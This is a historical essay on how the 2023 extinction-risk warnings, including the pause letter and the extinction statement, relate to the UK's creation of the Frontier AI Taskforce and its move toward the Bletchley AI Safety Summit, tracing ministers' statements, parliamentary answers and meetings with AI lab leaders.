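# Extinction-risk warnings and the UK's turn to frontier AI safety: the Frontier AI Taskforce and the Bletchley summit

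## The two warnings and British AI policy before them

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a British government unit that examined the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangers. The AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was the first international summit on AI safety. Both resulted from a change in government policy that took about eight months. In March 2023 ministers still treated AI mainly as a source of economic growth, and in a white paper (a statement of proposed government policy) they judged it premature to regulate the new general-purpose models. By the end of the year the Taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a permanent government body for testing such models.

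Two public warnings appeared in those months. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter (the pause letter) asking laboratories to stop training their largest systems for at least six months. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence on the risk of human extinction from AI (the extinction statement). Despite the timing, it is hard to tell whether the warnings caused the change in British policy, because ChatGPT, the AI companies, advisers, economic ambition and national security were also possible influences.

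### Foundation models and frontier AI

The AI systems that British officials had in mind in the 2010s mostly did one job each. A recommendation system chose what a social media user saw next, and AlphaZero, from the London company DeepMind, played board games. A foundation model, which its developer trains on very large amounts of data, can do many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. Most people first encountered one through ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by early 2023 and had grown faster than any earlier app.

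If an employer uses software to sort job applications, the equality regulator can ask whether that software discriminates. A foundation model has no single use to examine, and the company that trained it may know little about what its customers do with it. Some of the dangers also come from what the model can do, whoever uses it. These are the arguments for examining the model and its developer as well as each use.

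"Frontier AI" is a narrower term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which people single out because they may have new and dangerous abilities. A model drops out of the category as better ones appear. The term became common during 2023. According to Ritchie and colleagues, people were worried about abilities useful in, for example, cyber or biological attacks. The computing power needed for the most capable models was also growing about fourfold a year, so a government could regulate only a handful of models and leave most AI companies alone. Critics replied that such rules would centralise power and draw effort towards speculative risks. In a later paper on scenarios for 2030, the UK government noted that frontier models could be powerful or risky without being artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people at almost any task. In 2023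 the companies at the frontier, "the labs" from here on, were chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

### The pause letter

The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were among the founders of the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In its 29 March report on the letter, Fortune (2023) described the institute as one of the most vocal advocates of AI regulation. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused charities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first saw the letter when the institute asked them to sign.

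The main request in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was that all AI laboratories immediately stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts should write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, and products already on the market could stay there.

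A second set of requests concerned government. The institute wanted developers to work with policymakers on:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking, to tell real material from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

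A government could adopt most of this list without interrupting any training runs, so it could reject the pause without rejecting the whole letter.

In its letter, the institute argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It raised dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but did not use the word "extinction".

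The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", an obvious gap in its central demand. The Future of Life Institute replied in its FAQs that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. It also said six months was too short for rivals abroad to catch up, which is in some tension with its admission, in the same document, that the accompanying reforms would take longer than six months. The institute seems to have hoped more for political will than for finished rules by September, and it pointed to a precedent in biology, where scientists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA before agreeing on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975.

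The number of signatures on the letter is less certain than the usual round figure suggests. Fortune reported over 1,100 names on 29 March. The letter had leaked onto social media before the Future of Life Institute was ready, and some people maliciously added the names of others who had never signed. On 31 March, Akhil (2023), in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, put the total above 30,000, but the institute's PDF of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 5 May, gives 27,565. The institute may have removed invalid signatures in between. The total on its website in August 2026 was 31,810.

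By the institute's count on 31 March, the signatories included over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. Among them were well-known figures such as Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and prominent academics such as Bengio, Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu. British institutions were well represented. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Huw Price and Shahar Avin came from Cambridge, where all three had ties to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Michael Osborne and Andrew Briggs came from Oxford. Three DeepMind researchers, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, also signed. Ritchie and colleagues also name the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who became head of the Taskforce three months later. Neither Hogarth nor the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic appear among the prominent names in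 the institute's May PDF, though that list is only a sample.

### The extinction statement

Those three chief executives did sign the second warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its entire text is one 22-word sentence, in which the signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The statement was deliberately short. The organisers wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared the concern. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post published on the day of release, put the aim more bluntly as bringing the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can hold in public without seeming cranks. A short text also left signatories little to disagree with, whereas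 the Future of Life Institute had explained that some signatories of its pause letter did not fully agree with it.

DailyAI (2023) counted 350 signatories at release, about a hundredth of the pause letter's eventual total, but the organisers had verified each by email or personal contact. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) begins its list of notable signatories with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed: Bengio, Martin Hellman and Geoffrey Hinton, the British-born pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak freely about the risks. Other signatories included professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate change and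 nuclear technology. Some people, including Bengio and Russell, signed both warnings.

It is much less clear what the signatories wanted anyone to do. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called for guardrails, institutions and an international effort on the scale of nuclear diplomacy. The sentence that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed includes none of these proposals. It is addressed to no one, sets no deadline and would not have required the labs to pause training for even a day. Their signatures still carried unusual weight because they were building the technology they warned about.

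Anyone can check whether a government backed a six-month moratorium. The extinction statement is harder to compare with policy, because hardly any government would oppose making extinction risk a priority, and almost any safety measure it took afterwards would fit the statement. A match between the statement and later British policy is therefore weak evidence that the statement led to the policy.

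### British policy from 2016 to 2022

British politicians had been discussing AI regulation since 2016 and had decided early on to wait and rely on existing regulators. In October 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee worried about bias in AI systems but wanted more study before any rules. A House of Lords committee on AI, led by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, reached a similar view in April 2018, in a report that dealt mainly with ethics. UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) lists the five principles the committee proposed, on matters such as fairness, privacy and education. The last principle is that no AI should have autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". The peers had considered superintelligent machines and concluded, in a passage that Ritchie and colleagues quote, that the real risks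 were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". They thought general AI legislation inappropriate at that stage, and ministers agreed.

After Britain left the European Union, ministers began to present this restraint as a competitive advantage. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) was a ten-year plan to make the country "a global AI superpower", with what the government hoped would be the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world. It defended leaving AI to the regulators of each sector on the grounds that harms from AI are often extensions of familiar harms, that it is difficult to say which part of a system is the AI, and that AI's effects are hard to separate from those of other technologies. It also argued that uses are too varied for one law to settle the detail, and that existing regulators had already started work and could respond faster than a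 new regime. The government admitted the drawbacks, such as contradictory rules and problems that fall between two regulators, and promised a white paper for early 2022, which arrived more than a year late.

The fullest statement of the policy before ChatGPT is *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, which the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published in July 2022. Britain had no law written specifically for AI, only a patchwork of data protection, equality and sector rules, and the department proposed to keep it that way for now. Regulators would apply a common set of principles without statutory force, and would try guidance or voluntary measures first. The department wanted to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", and asked regulators to focus on high-risk concerns "rather than hypothetical or low risks". The paper mentions large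 language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, in a question about protecting people's existing rights when developers train on material from the web.

The same Lords committee of 2018 had, however, recommended that the government convene a global summit in London by the end of 2019, with governments, industry, academics and civil society on as equal a footing as possible. The summit was meant to produce a common framework for the ethical development and use of AI, not to address catastrophic risk. Ministers quoted the recommendation in their *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), then described their new AI bodies and an industry package of up to £0.95 billion, but did not take up the proposal for a summit.

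Boris Johnson came closer in September 2019, when he asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race" (Johnson, 2019, *PM speech to the UN General Assembly*). Most of the speech was about surveillance, data and smart household appliances, and Johnson called himself an optimist. But he also called for global principles on emerging technology and invited the assembly to a summit in London the next year. According to Ritchie and colleagues, policy did not immediately follow.

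The concern appears most explicitly near the end of the 2021 strategy, where the UK government stated that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose aims diverge from those of the people it should serve. The Office for AI, a small policy unit, was to coordinate assessments of long-term risk across government. Officials were also to work with defence, national security and leading researchers on preventing catastrophic risks, a task that the strategy's timetable puts in its slowest category, "next 12 months and beyond". Ten months later, the government published the paper steering regulators away from hypothetical risks. The idea had therefore reached Whitehall before the two warnings of 2023, but it had not changed how the government meant to regulate.

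Rishi Sunak became Prime Minister in October 2022, the third that year, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He had extensive connections in Silicon Valley and looked to technology to revive an economy with weak productivity growth and stagnant business investment. In February 2023 he moved AI policy into a new ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), under Michelle Donelan. His office, No 10, could take up a subject directly when he cared about it. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, approached AI as a security matter, and its National Cyber Security Centre had already led work on an international document about protecting the data supply chains of AI systems. But DSIT inherited the AI policy of July 2022, and the white paper of March 2023 kept that policy's main principle of regulating uses.

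## March and April 2023: a taskforce created for growth, and a letter the government did not follow

The government announced the Taskforce on 13 March 2023, nine days before the date on the pause letter. Its own advisers had asked for something similar in December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the AI Council, a committee of independent experts, sent ministers a memo on large language models. Five of the Council's members summarised the memo in an April 2023 briefing note, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that the Council had urged the government to act quickly to build "national capability" in these models, and to begin by asking universities and companies what kind of intervention would help.

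The Council's main worry was that Britain would fall behind. Only a few large companies could afford to train such models, and the longer the government waited, the harder the gap would be to close. The memo's examples were benefits such as personal tutors for students, summaries of patient records for doctors and quicker answers for people looking for public services. Lawrence and colleagues also listed harms from the models already in use, including bias, false information, lost privacy, monopoly and lost jobs, but they did not list extinction.

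Ministers took a similar view that winter. In February an MP asked what DSIT had done to assess the safety of "human-level machine learning systems". Paul Scully, a junior minister there, replied on the 20th that officials were working on a white paper. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Scully (2023) wrote that they had started by asking how best to realise AI's "full economic and societal potential", and their answer was to regulate it by context.

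### The Taskforce and the Budget

The Taskforce first appeared in the UK government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023*, an update to the 2021 national security and foreign policy strategy. *How Refreshing?*, an assessment by the defence think tank RUSI, dates the update to 13 March. Most of the update concerns Russia, China and defence spending. One paragraph covers the Taskforce, in a chapter on "strategic advantage" that treats science and technology as a source of national power.

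In that paragraph, which does not mention safety, the government said it was acting because ChatGPT and Google's chatbot, Bard, had shown what foundation models could do. It wanted Britain "at the forefront of this technology". Experts from government and industry would "advance UK sovereign capability" in foundation models, advise ministers directly, and report to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. One of their first jobs would be to propose a mission and a set of investments that would benefit society and the economy.

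The meaning of "sovereign capability" is unclear. The government applied a formula from 2021, "own, collaborate, access", to its priority technologies, including AI. Britain would own some capabilities, develop others with partners and secure access to the rest. A sovereign capability in foundation models could therefore have meant anything from a British rival to ChatGPT, which the government did not promise, to a dependable contract with an American company.

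The Budget followed two days later, on 15 March. The Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, told MPs he was committing around £900 million "because AI needs computing horsepower", according to Computing's *UK pledges £900 million towards exascale supercomputer*. The money was for an exascale supercomputer, which performs a billion billion operations a second, and for an AI Research Resource that would give researchers more computing power. The government also repeated its promise of a taskforce, according to Research Live's *UK budget provides AI investment and R&D support*, but did not yet give it a budget.

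The £900 million was also approximate and conditional. *UK Exascale comes a big step closer*, from EPCC, Edinburgh University's supercomputing centre, quotes the commitment to spend "in the region of" that sum, "subject to the usual business case processes". Freeman (2023), in *ICT*, repeated the condition when answering a question as a DSIT minister on 22 March, the date on the pause letter.

Ministers had announced the Taskforce and most of the money for computing by then, so the Future of Life Institute's letter cannot explain either decision. The government said ChatGPT had prompted both, so ChatGPT can at least partly explain them.

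### The white paper

The letter is dated 22 March, but the institute first circulated it under embargo, and most people in Britain heard of it a week later, which happened to be the day the government published its white paper. *UK's plans for AI Regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, mentioned the coincidence in its headline.

The government had already described the white paper's approach on 16 March, before the letter was published, which suggests that the paper was not a rejection of the letter. *Government commits up to £3.5 billion to future of tech and science*, a UK government press release about the Budget, promised a paper that would focus on the applications of AI "rather than setting rigid rules" and would raise business confidence, investment, public trust and productivity.

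The white paper kept to this. In the foreword, Donelan warned that a "heavy-handed and rigid approach can stifle innovation and slow AI adoption", and said the government would look at the context in which people use AI "rather than target specific technologies". Foundation models fit badly into such a scheme because they have many uses. The government acknowledged the difficulty and promised "careful attention" to how these models might interact with its framework, but concluded, in a passage that Ritchie and colleagues quote, that it would be "premature to take specific regulatory action in response to foundation models".

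Its reasons were that specific rules would risk "stifling innovation, preventing AI adoption, and distorting the UK's thriving AI ecosystem". These were objections to regulating too early, not claims that the models were safe, and elsewhere in the paper the government accepted that rapid advances might create new or unforeseen risks. According to Walker Morris (2023), a law firm that summarised the paper a week later, large language models were to be a core focus of the government's monitoring and risk assessment. But the central functions that would do this work did not exist yet, and the government expected to publish plans for setting them up during the next six months.

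In the meantime, existing regulators would do the work. They could decide for themselves how to treat large language models, and might, for example, require developers to disclose what data they had trained on, Tech Monitor reported. Critics including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, complained that the paper covered general-purpose models too little.

Because "premature" was a judgement about timing, ministers could start talking about frontier AI in a new way that summer without withdrawing the white paper or admitting that the government had been wrong in March.

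### The government's answer to the pause letter

On 30 March, the day after the letter became widely known, an MP asked the Technology Secretary whether she would respond to it. Scully answered for her on 17 April, in the most direct official response to the letter.

Scully (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, began by praising British companies "like Deepmind" for responsible innovation (three DeepMind researchers had signed the letter). He then gave three reasons to discount the letter: people had questioned whether some of the signatures were real, some of the researchers whose work the institute cited had apparently raised concerns, and the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government".

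The first point was true but out of date. The Future of Life Institute had improved its checks after the false signatures of the first days, and on 31 March it said that the names at the top of the list were genuine.

Scully's second point was accurate, but it supported his case less than it seemed to. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* summarised the complaints, which came from researchers whose work included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models. These critics also wanted a dramatic change in how companies approached AI, and were not defending the government's position.

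The third point is the weakest. The institute addressed its main request to laboratories, as Scully implied, but it proposed a government moratorium as a fallback, so a government could be an intended reader without being named in the letter.

In the rest of the answer, Scully listed only existing work and plans: the white paper's principles, a planned central team to monitor future risks, work on technical standards, and the Taskforce, which he said would "strengthen UK capability". He wrote that the risk team was "aligned with the calls to action" in the letter, and that the government's overall approach was "in line with efforts to develop shared safety protocols". The comparison had some basis, since the institute had asked for better governance as well as a pause. Scully did not say whether the government supported or opposed a six-month halt.

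Also on 30 March, a member of the Lords asked whether Britain would work with partners on the United Nations Security Council to pause advanced AI for six months. The Foreign Office's reply, also of 17 April, repeats almost word for word Scully's remark that the letter was not targeted at the UK, then refers to the white paper's commitment to work with international partners (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). It does not mention the Security Council or a pause. The shared wording suggests that the two departments had agreed on a line.

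These two written answers show that the government knew of the letter and had considered how to reply, but had not changed policy in response four weeks after the letter's date. Neither answer includes an argument against a pause on its merits. Ministers could have borrowed one from BCS, the professional body for the computing industry. BCS's *Helping AI grow up without pressing pause* described a pause as unrealistic and likely to delay useful research on climate change and disease.

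### Parliament and the letter

The letter had come up in the House of Commons that same day, during a debate on a data protection bill. Damian Collins, a Conservative who had chaired the committee on digital policy, mentioned the call for a six-month pause by "a number of tech executives, including Elon Musk". He took it as a sign of a coming problem with systems that decide faster than people can analyse them.

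Collins did not ask the government to adopt the pause. He thought countries might consider moratoriums on AI in weapons that nobody could control, as they had with chemical weapons. He then discussed how social media companies use people's data to recommend harmful material. After this, Collins (2023), in *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*, made the demand that historians of the period quote: "there must be an onus on companies to demonstrate that their systems are safe". He wanted companies to show regulators what data they had gathered and how they were using it, and earlier attention to how they tested their systems before release.

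This relates to the institute's demand that developers make systems safe beyond reasonable doubt. But Collins was mostly discussing products that collect personal data, and his proposal would not have stopped anyone from training a larger model. Scully (2023) closed the debate for the government in *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill Debate*. He brought up the white paper while discussing biased algorithms and said ministers needed to stay flexible. He did not mention the letter, although his written answer about it has the same date.

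In the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones, who had led the 2018 inquiry into AI, criticised the white paper more broadly. Ritchie and colleagues quote his July speech alongside Collins, but he had published much the same criticism in the week after the letter appeared, in PoliticsHome's *The long-awaited AI Governance White Paper falls far short*. He found it "ironic" that technologists had called for robust governance just as the government published proposals "barely worthy of the name". He wrote that the plan amounted to "toothless exhortation" by regulators with no new powers, and that nobody would oversee AI development in areas without a regulator.

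Clement-Jones used the letter as evidence that people were worried. He took up its request for better governance but not its call for a pause. The risks he wanted the government to regulate included live facial recognition and financial algorithms as well as generative AI. He also argued that British developers would have to meet European and American standards anyway if they wanted to sell abroad.

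By the summer Clement-Jones was somewhat cooler about the letter. In *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (Clement-Jones, 2023), he told the Lords on 24 July that a thousand technologists had called for a moratorium in March and another thousand had since called AI a force for good, so peers should separate hype from reality. He repeated the line about toothless exhortation and asked the minister what the Taskforce was "designed to do and how", a fair question more than four months after its announcement.

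Most of the pressure on ministers that spring was for standards and leadership, which the government could agree to much more easily than restricting a company in London. When MPs questioned the department on 3 May, Tim Loughton, a former Conservative minister, compared AI to genetic engineering, and Labour's Darren Jones asked about faked videos in elections. LBC's *MPs raise concerns about AI 'explosion'* (2023) reports the answers of Chloe Smith, who was covering Donelan's maternity leave. She told them the government's approach would be "proportionate, pro-innovative and adaptable". Greg Clark, the Conservative chairman of the Science and Technology Committee, asked whether Britain should take the lead on international standards for AI. Smith replied, "I think the short answer there is yes".

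Outside Parliament, the letter brought the subject to a wide audience. CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*, from the Cambridge centre where several signatories worked, lists interviews on Radio 4's *World at One*, the BBC World Service and other programmes. Written answers would not show any influence the letter had on ministers through public opinion, so the lack of any mention of a pause in them does not prove that the letter had no effect.

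### What the £100 million was for

On 24 April, a week after Scully's answers, Sunak and Donelan gave the Taskforce £100 million in "initial start-up funding". They modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's supply of COVID-19 vaccines. The money later paid for testing frontier AI.

The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* says the Taskforce would invest the money in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement, to create opportunities for domestic innovation". Procurement here meant that the state would buy AI products, and the government expected to launch the first pilots in public services within six months. The government did not explain what "infrastructure" covered, though it also wanted the Taskforce to help decide how to spend the £900 million for computing.

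The stated aims were "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models". Ministers expected faster diagnoses, new drugs and less paperwork for teachers. They cited research suggesting that broad adoption could triple national productivity growth, and a prediction that the technology would raise global GDP by 7 per cent over a decade.

Safety was much more prominent in the press release than it had been on 13 March. "Safe" and "safety" occur about a dozen times, usually beside "reliable" or "reliability". The government wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety", and Donelan went further, calling safety and reliability "the greatest capability we can develop" and saying the Taskforce would prioritise them. This emphasis should be taken seriously, but Donelan also valued safety because it would give the public and businesses "the trust they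 need to confidently adopt this technology", which would in turn lead to growth.

On that reasoning, a safe model is one that a hospital or school can depend on. The government did not mention extinction, loss of human control or models that could help someone build a weapon, and it set aside no money for examining the labs' models before release. National security came up only in passing, in Sunak's hope for advances in "healthcare and security" and in a supportive quotation from Marc Warner, the head of the AI company Faculty and one of the five AI Council members behind the April briefing.

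The white paper is a simpler explanation for the new emphasis on safety than the pause letter, although the timing allows for the letter's influence. The white paper already had safety among its principles, and the government cited it in the press release as the source of its approach. The Cabinet had also discussed AI the week before and agreed on the need to keep public confidence. The letter may have made that need feel more pressing, but the press release does not mention the letter.

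Lawrence and colleagues had meanwhile suggested a different use for a national body. They based it on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which the United States set up in 1915 because it feared losing its lead in aviation to Europe. At Langley Field in Virginia, the committee's engineers and pilots tested each new aircraft before it went into service, but did not build aircraft themselves. At a British "proving ground", government researchers would likewise test AI models that private companies had built.

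This proposal is closer to what the Taskforce became than anything ministers announced in April. Lawrence and colleagues also recommended using procurement to build up British companies and making the public sector an early customer, the parts of their advice that matched the £100 million plan. They wrote after the letter appeared, so their briefing cannot prove that the idea of state testing arose independently of it. But they justified the proving ground by citing Britain's national priorities and the need to understand what the models could do and where they failed, without relying on the warnings about giant AI experiments.

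The government had still not chosen a chair to run the Taskforce, but planned to announce one later in the summer. Until then, Matt Clifford, chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of ambitious research, would advise Sunak and Donelan on how to set it up.

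## May and June 2023: the lab leaders in Downing Street, the extinction statement and the decision to hold a summit

On 24 April, the day he gave the Taskforce its £100 million, Sunak also met DeepMind. The UK government's register of his outside meetings, *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2023* (2023), lists the subject as "the opportunities and risks of frontier Artificial Intelligence development" and Britain's role in it. The current version of the register dates from October, when "frontier AI" had become the government's term, so officials may have chosen the wording well after the meeting. Still, Sunak seems to have discussed the risks of the most capable models with one of their makers five weeks before the extinction statement, on a day when his public announcement was mostly about hospitals, schools and productivity.

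### Hinton's resignation and the G7

Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google became public on 1 May. In 2012 he and his students had built AlexNet, the image-recognition system that persuaded many researchers that today's methods were promising. According to Ritchie and colleagues, he now said he had some regrets about his life's work. He told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI might "keep us around for a while to keep the power stations running" and that he was not sure there was a solution, STV News reported in *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*.

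Ministers from two British departments met Hinton, the best-known scientist warning about AI, soon afterwards and before the extinction statement appeared. Jonathan Berry, a junior minister at DSIT, saw him on 10 May "to discuss AI", according to the meetings register of DSIT (2023). Alex Burghart, a minister at the Cabinet Office, saw him on 18 May to "discuss AI risks", according to the register of the Cabinet Office (2023). These one-line entries reveal little about what was said, and Sunak's own register lists no meeting with Hinton that quarter.

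Sunak was in Japan on 18 May for the G7 summit in Hiroshima. He told reporters that companies should develop AI "safely and securely and with guardrails in place", and that he wanted regulation to evolve as quickly as the technology. Bloomberg's *Sunak Strikes Cautious Tone on AI in Call for G-7 Regulation* (2023) presented the remarks as a sign that some leaders were becoming more nervous. The remarks did not contradict the white paper, but the emphasis had moved from innovation towards safety in the seven weeks since its publication.

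### The meeting of 24 May

On the evening of Wednesday 24 May, Sunak and Chloe Smith, the acting Technology Secretary, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Government officials sat on Sunak's side of the cabinet table and some of the executives' advisers sat on the other, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025).

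No 10 published a joint statement the same day, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Its best-known sentence records that Sunak and the three chief executives discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". In this debate, an existential threat is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The government had not mentioned such threats when it announced the Taskforce's funding a month earlier.

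Most of the statement was closer to the policy of the spring. Sunak called AI "the defining technology of our time" and presented the white paper as a deliberately agile response to it. Like Donelan in April, he argued for guardrails so that the public could have confidence in AI. His more novel point was that AI safety would increasingly be a matter for countries to handle together, and that Britain was "well placed to lead" the discussion. In a tweet that evening, quoted by EM360Tech, he said the whole meeting was about how Britain could provide "international leadership on AI".

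The chief executives' only written promises were to help the government keep its approach up to date with the technology and to "work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce". The second promise directly follows a passage on improving public services and is presented as a way to achieve those improvements. The statement adds only afterwards that the Taskforce would advance approaches to AI safety. It also says the participants discussed voluntary measures that the labs were considering, but does not name any.

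The joint statement does not mention model access, but TIME reports that at the meeting Sunak got each of the three executives to agree to let the government test their latest models before release. He announced such a commitment on 12 June, and TIME's separate profile of Matt Clifford dates the deals to June. Both dates could be right if the executives agreed in principle in May and their staff settled the wording afterwards. The longer TIME article describes roughly this sequence, although what "access" meant in practice remained unsettled for months.

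Two days later, on 26 May, Sunak met Sundar Pichai, head of Google's parent company Alphabet, at a government office in Darlington. According to the UK government's account, *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023), they discussed growth and Britain's ambition to be a science and technology superpower. The UK government register also lists the white paper, "regulatory guardrails" and Google's British investments as topics.

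The Daily Mail's version the next day was much more dramatic. In *Sunak and Google plot way to keep an eye on AI*, David Churchill reported that Sunak believed the white paper was already out of date and planned a rapid overhaul of regulation, and that he and Pichai had discussed an international agency to police AI. Sunak may well have believed this privately, but the government was still citing the white paper with pride in June, so the article is better evidence of what people around Sunak were considering than of a decision.

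Sunak's register for the quarter lists no separate meeting with OpenAI or Anthropic, and no meeting about AI with any academic or campaign group. Google DeepMind was among about thirty guests, most of them from technology companies, at a No 10 dinner on 12 June. According to DSIT, Berry held round tables with researchers and with bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Trades Union Congress, but these took place on 13 June, after Sunak had announced the summit.

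### Had the three already signed the extinction statement?

One detail in TIME's account of the 24 May meeting is hard to reconcile with the publication date of the extinction statement. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that Sunak asked the three executives why they had signed a worrying declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. That description fits the extinction statement but not the pause letter, which makes no such comparison. But the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement on 30 May, six days after the meeting.

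Altman, Hassabis and Amodei may have signed the statement privately beforehand, and all three names were on it when it came out. The organisers had checked some 350 signatories individually, which would have been hard to do in six days that included a three-day holiday weekend in both Britain and the United States. The text was therefore probably circulating before 24 May. This does not establish that the three men signed early or that Sunak knew about the statement. Someone, perhaps one of the labs or an adviser, would have had to tell him.

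The sources may also have run separate events together. TIME published its article twenty months later, and the meeting, the statement and the summit announcement had all happened within a fortnight. Another detail in the same passage looks like hindsight. Sunak invites the executives to a summit planned for "that November", but on 7 June the government was still saying only "this autumn". A Reuters report, carried by Inquirer Technology as *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023), noted the missing date. With two sources, the exchange is unlikely to have been invented, but both could easily be mistaken about when it happened.

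Sunak might instead have asked the question at a later meeting. His register lists no other meeting with all three executives before the end of June, though it might not cover phone calls. His public remarks do not settle the matter either. On 30 May he told broadcasters that he had met the companies the week before because of concern about safety, but he could naturally have said this whether or not he had already seen the statement.

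If Sunak did know about the signatures on 24 May, he learned of the extinction statement before the public did, and it could have influenced both the phrase "existential threats" and his request for access. The statement would then have mattered more to British policy, but as something the heads of the labs had to explain to him in private, before there was any public pressure. If the sources misremembered, Sunak raised extinction risk without prompting from the statement, and the explanation would have to be something earlier, such as Hinton's warnings, the April meeting with DeepMind, his advisers or the pause letter.

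TIME's story cannot be dismissed, because the three may well have signed early, but the evidence that they did is circumstantial. The dates they signed, or the briefing officials wrote for Sunak before the meeting, would probably settle the question. The joint statement is firmer evidence, and it shows that existential risk was on the Prime Minister's agenda six days before the extinction statement was public.

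### Sunak's reply to the extinction statement

The government had taken 18 days to answer a question about the pause letter, and a junior minister had given the answer. Sunak responded to the extinction statement himself on the day it appeared, retweeting it and writing, "The government is looking very carefully at this."

He also told broadcasters that day that people would be worried by reports that AI posed an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear war, and that he wanted them "to be reassured" that the government was examining it, according to STV News. As evidence he pointed to his meeting with the chief executives, where they had discussed guardrails and "the type of regulation that should be put in place". He had also raised AI at the G7 and would raise it again with President Biden the following week. He thought Britain could play a "leadership role" by working with other countries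 as well as companies.

Sunak did not say whether he agreed with the signatories. He also did not dispute the comparison with nuclear war, though he could have repeated the criticisms Scully had made in April. The extinction statement was easier to welcome, though, because it did not call for a pause and its signatories included three executives whom he had met six days before and whose companies he wanted in Britain.

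He did not announce any new rules either. On 31 May, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023), in the New Statesman, contrasted the statement with Britain's still light-touch policy. It also described a diplomatic problem. The European Union was finishing its AI Act, and companies might find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere. The United States already had a trade and technology council with the EU, and Britain had tried and failed to get something similar. Britain risked being squeezed between the two, which gave Sunak a reason to want an international role in AI even if he had thought extinction very unlikely.

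### Clifford's two years

The next warning came from inside the government, when Sunak's adviser Matt Clifford gave an interview to TalkTV on Monday 5 June. Newspapers took him to mean that AI could "kill many humans" within two years. The Irish Times ran the Press Association's report, with the same two-year timeframe, under the headline *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*.

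Clifford had made two claims, which shorter versions of his remarks tended to blur. He was fairly confident about misuse. He said people could already use AI to devise recipes for biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks, and that the models he expected in two years could make such threats deadly to "many humans – not all humans". He was more cautious about machines that surpass human intelligence, which he called in effect "a new species". He said expecting them within two years was at the "bullish end of the spectrum", meaning the optimistic end of forecasts. Asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he replied, "I think it is not zero."

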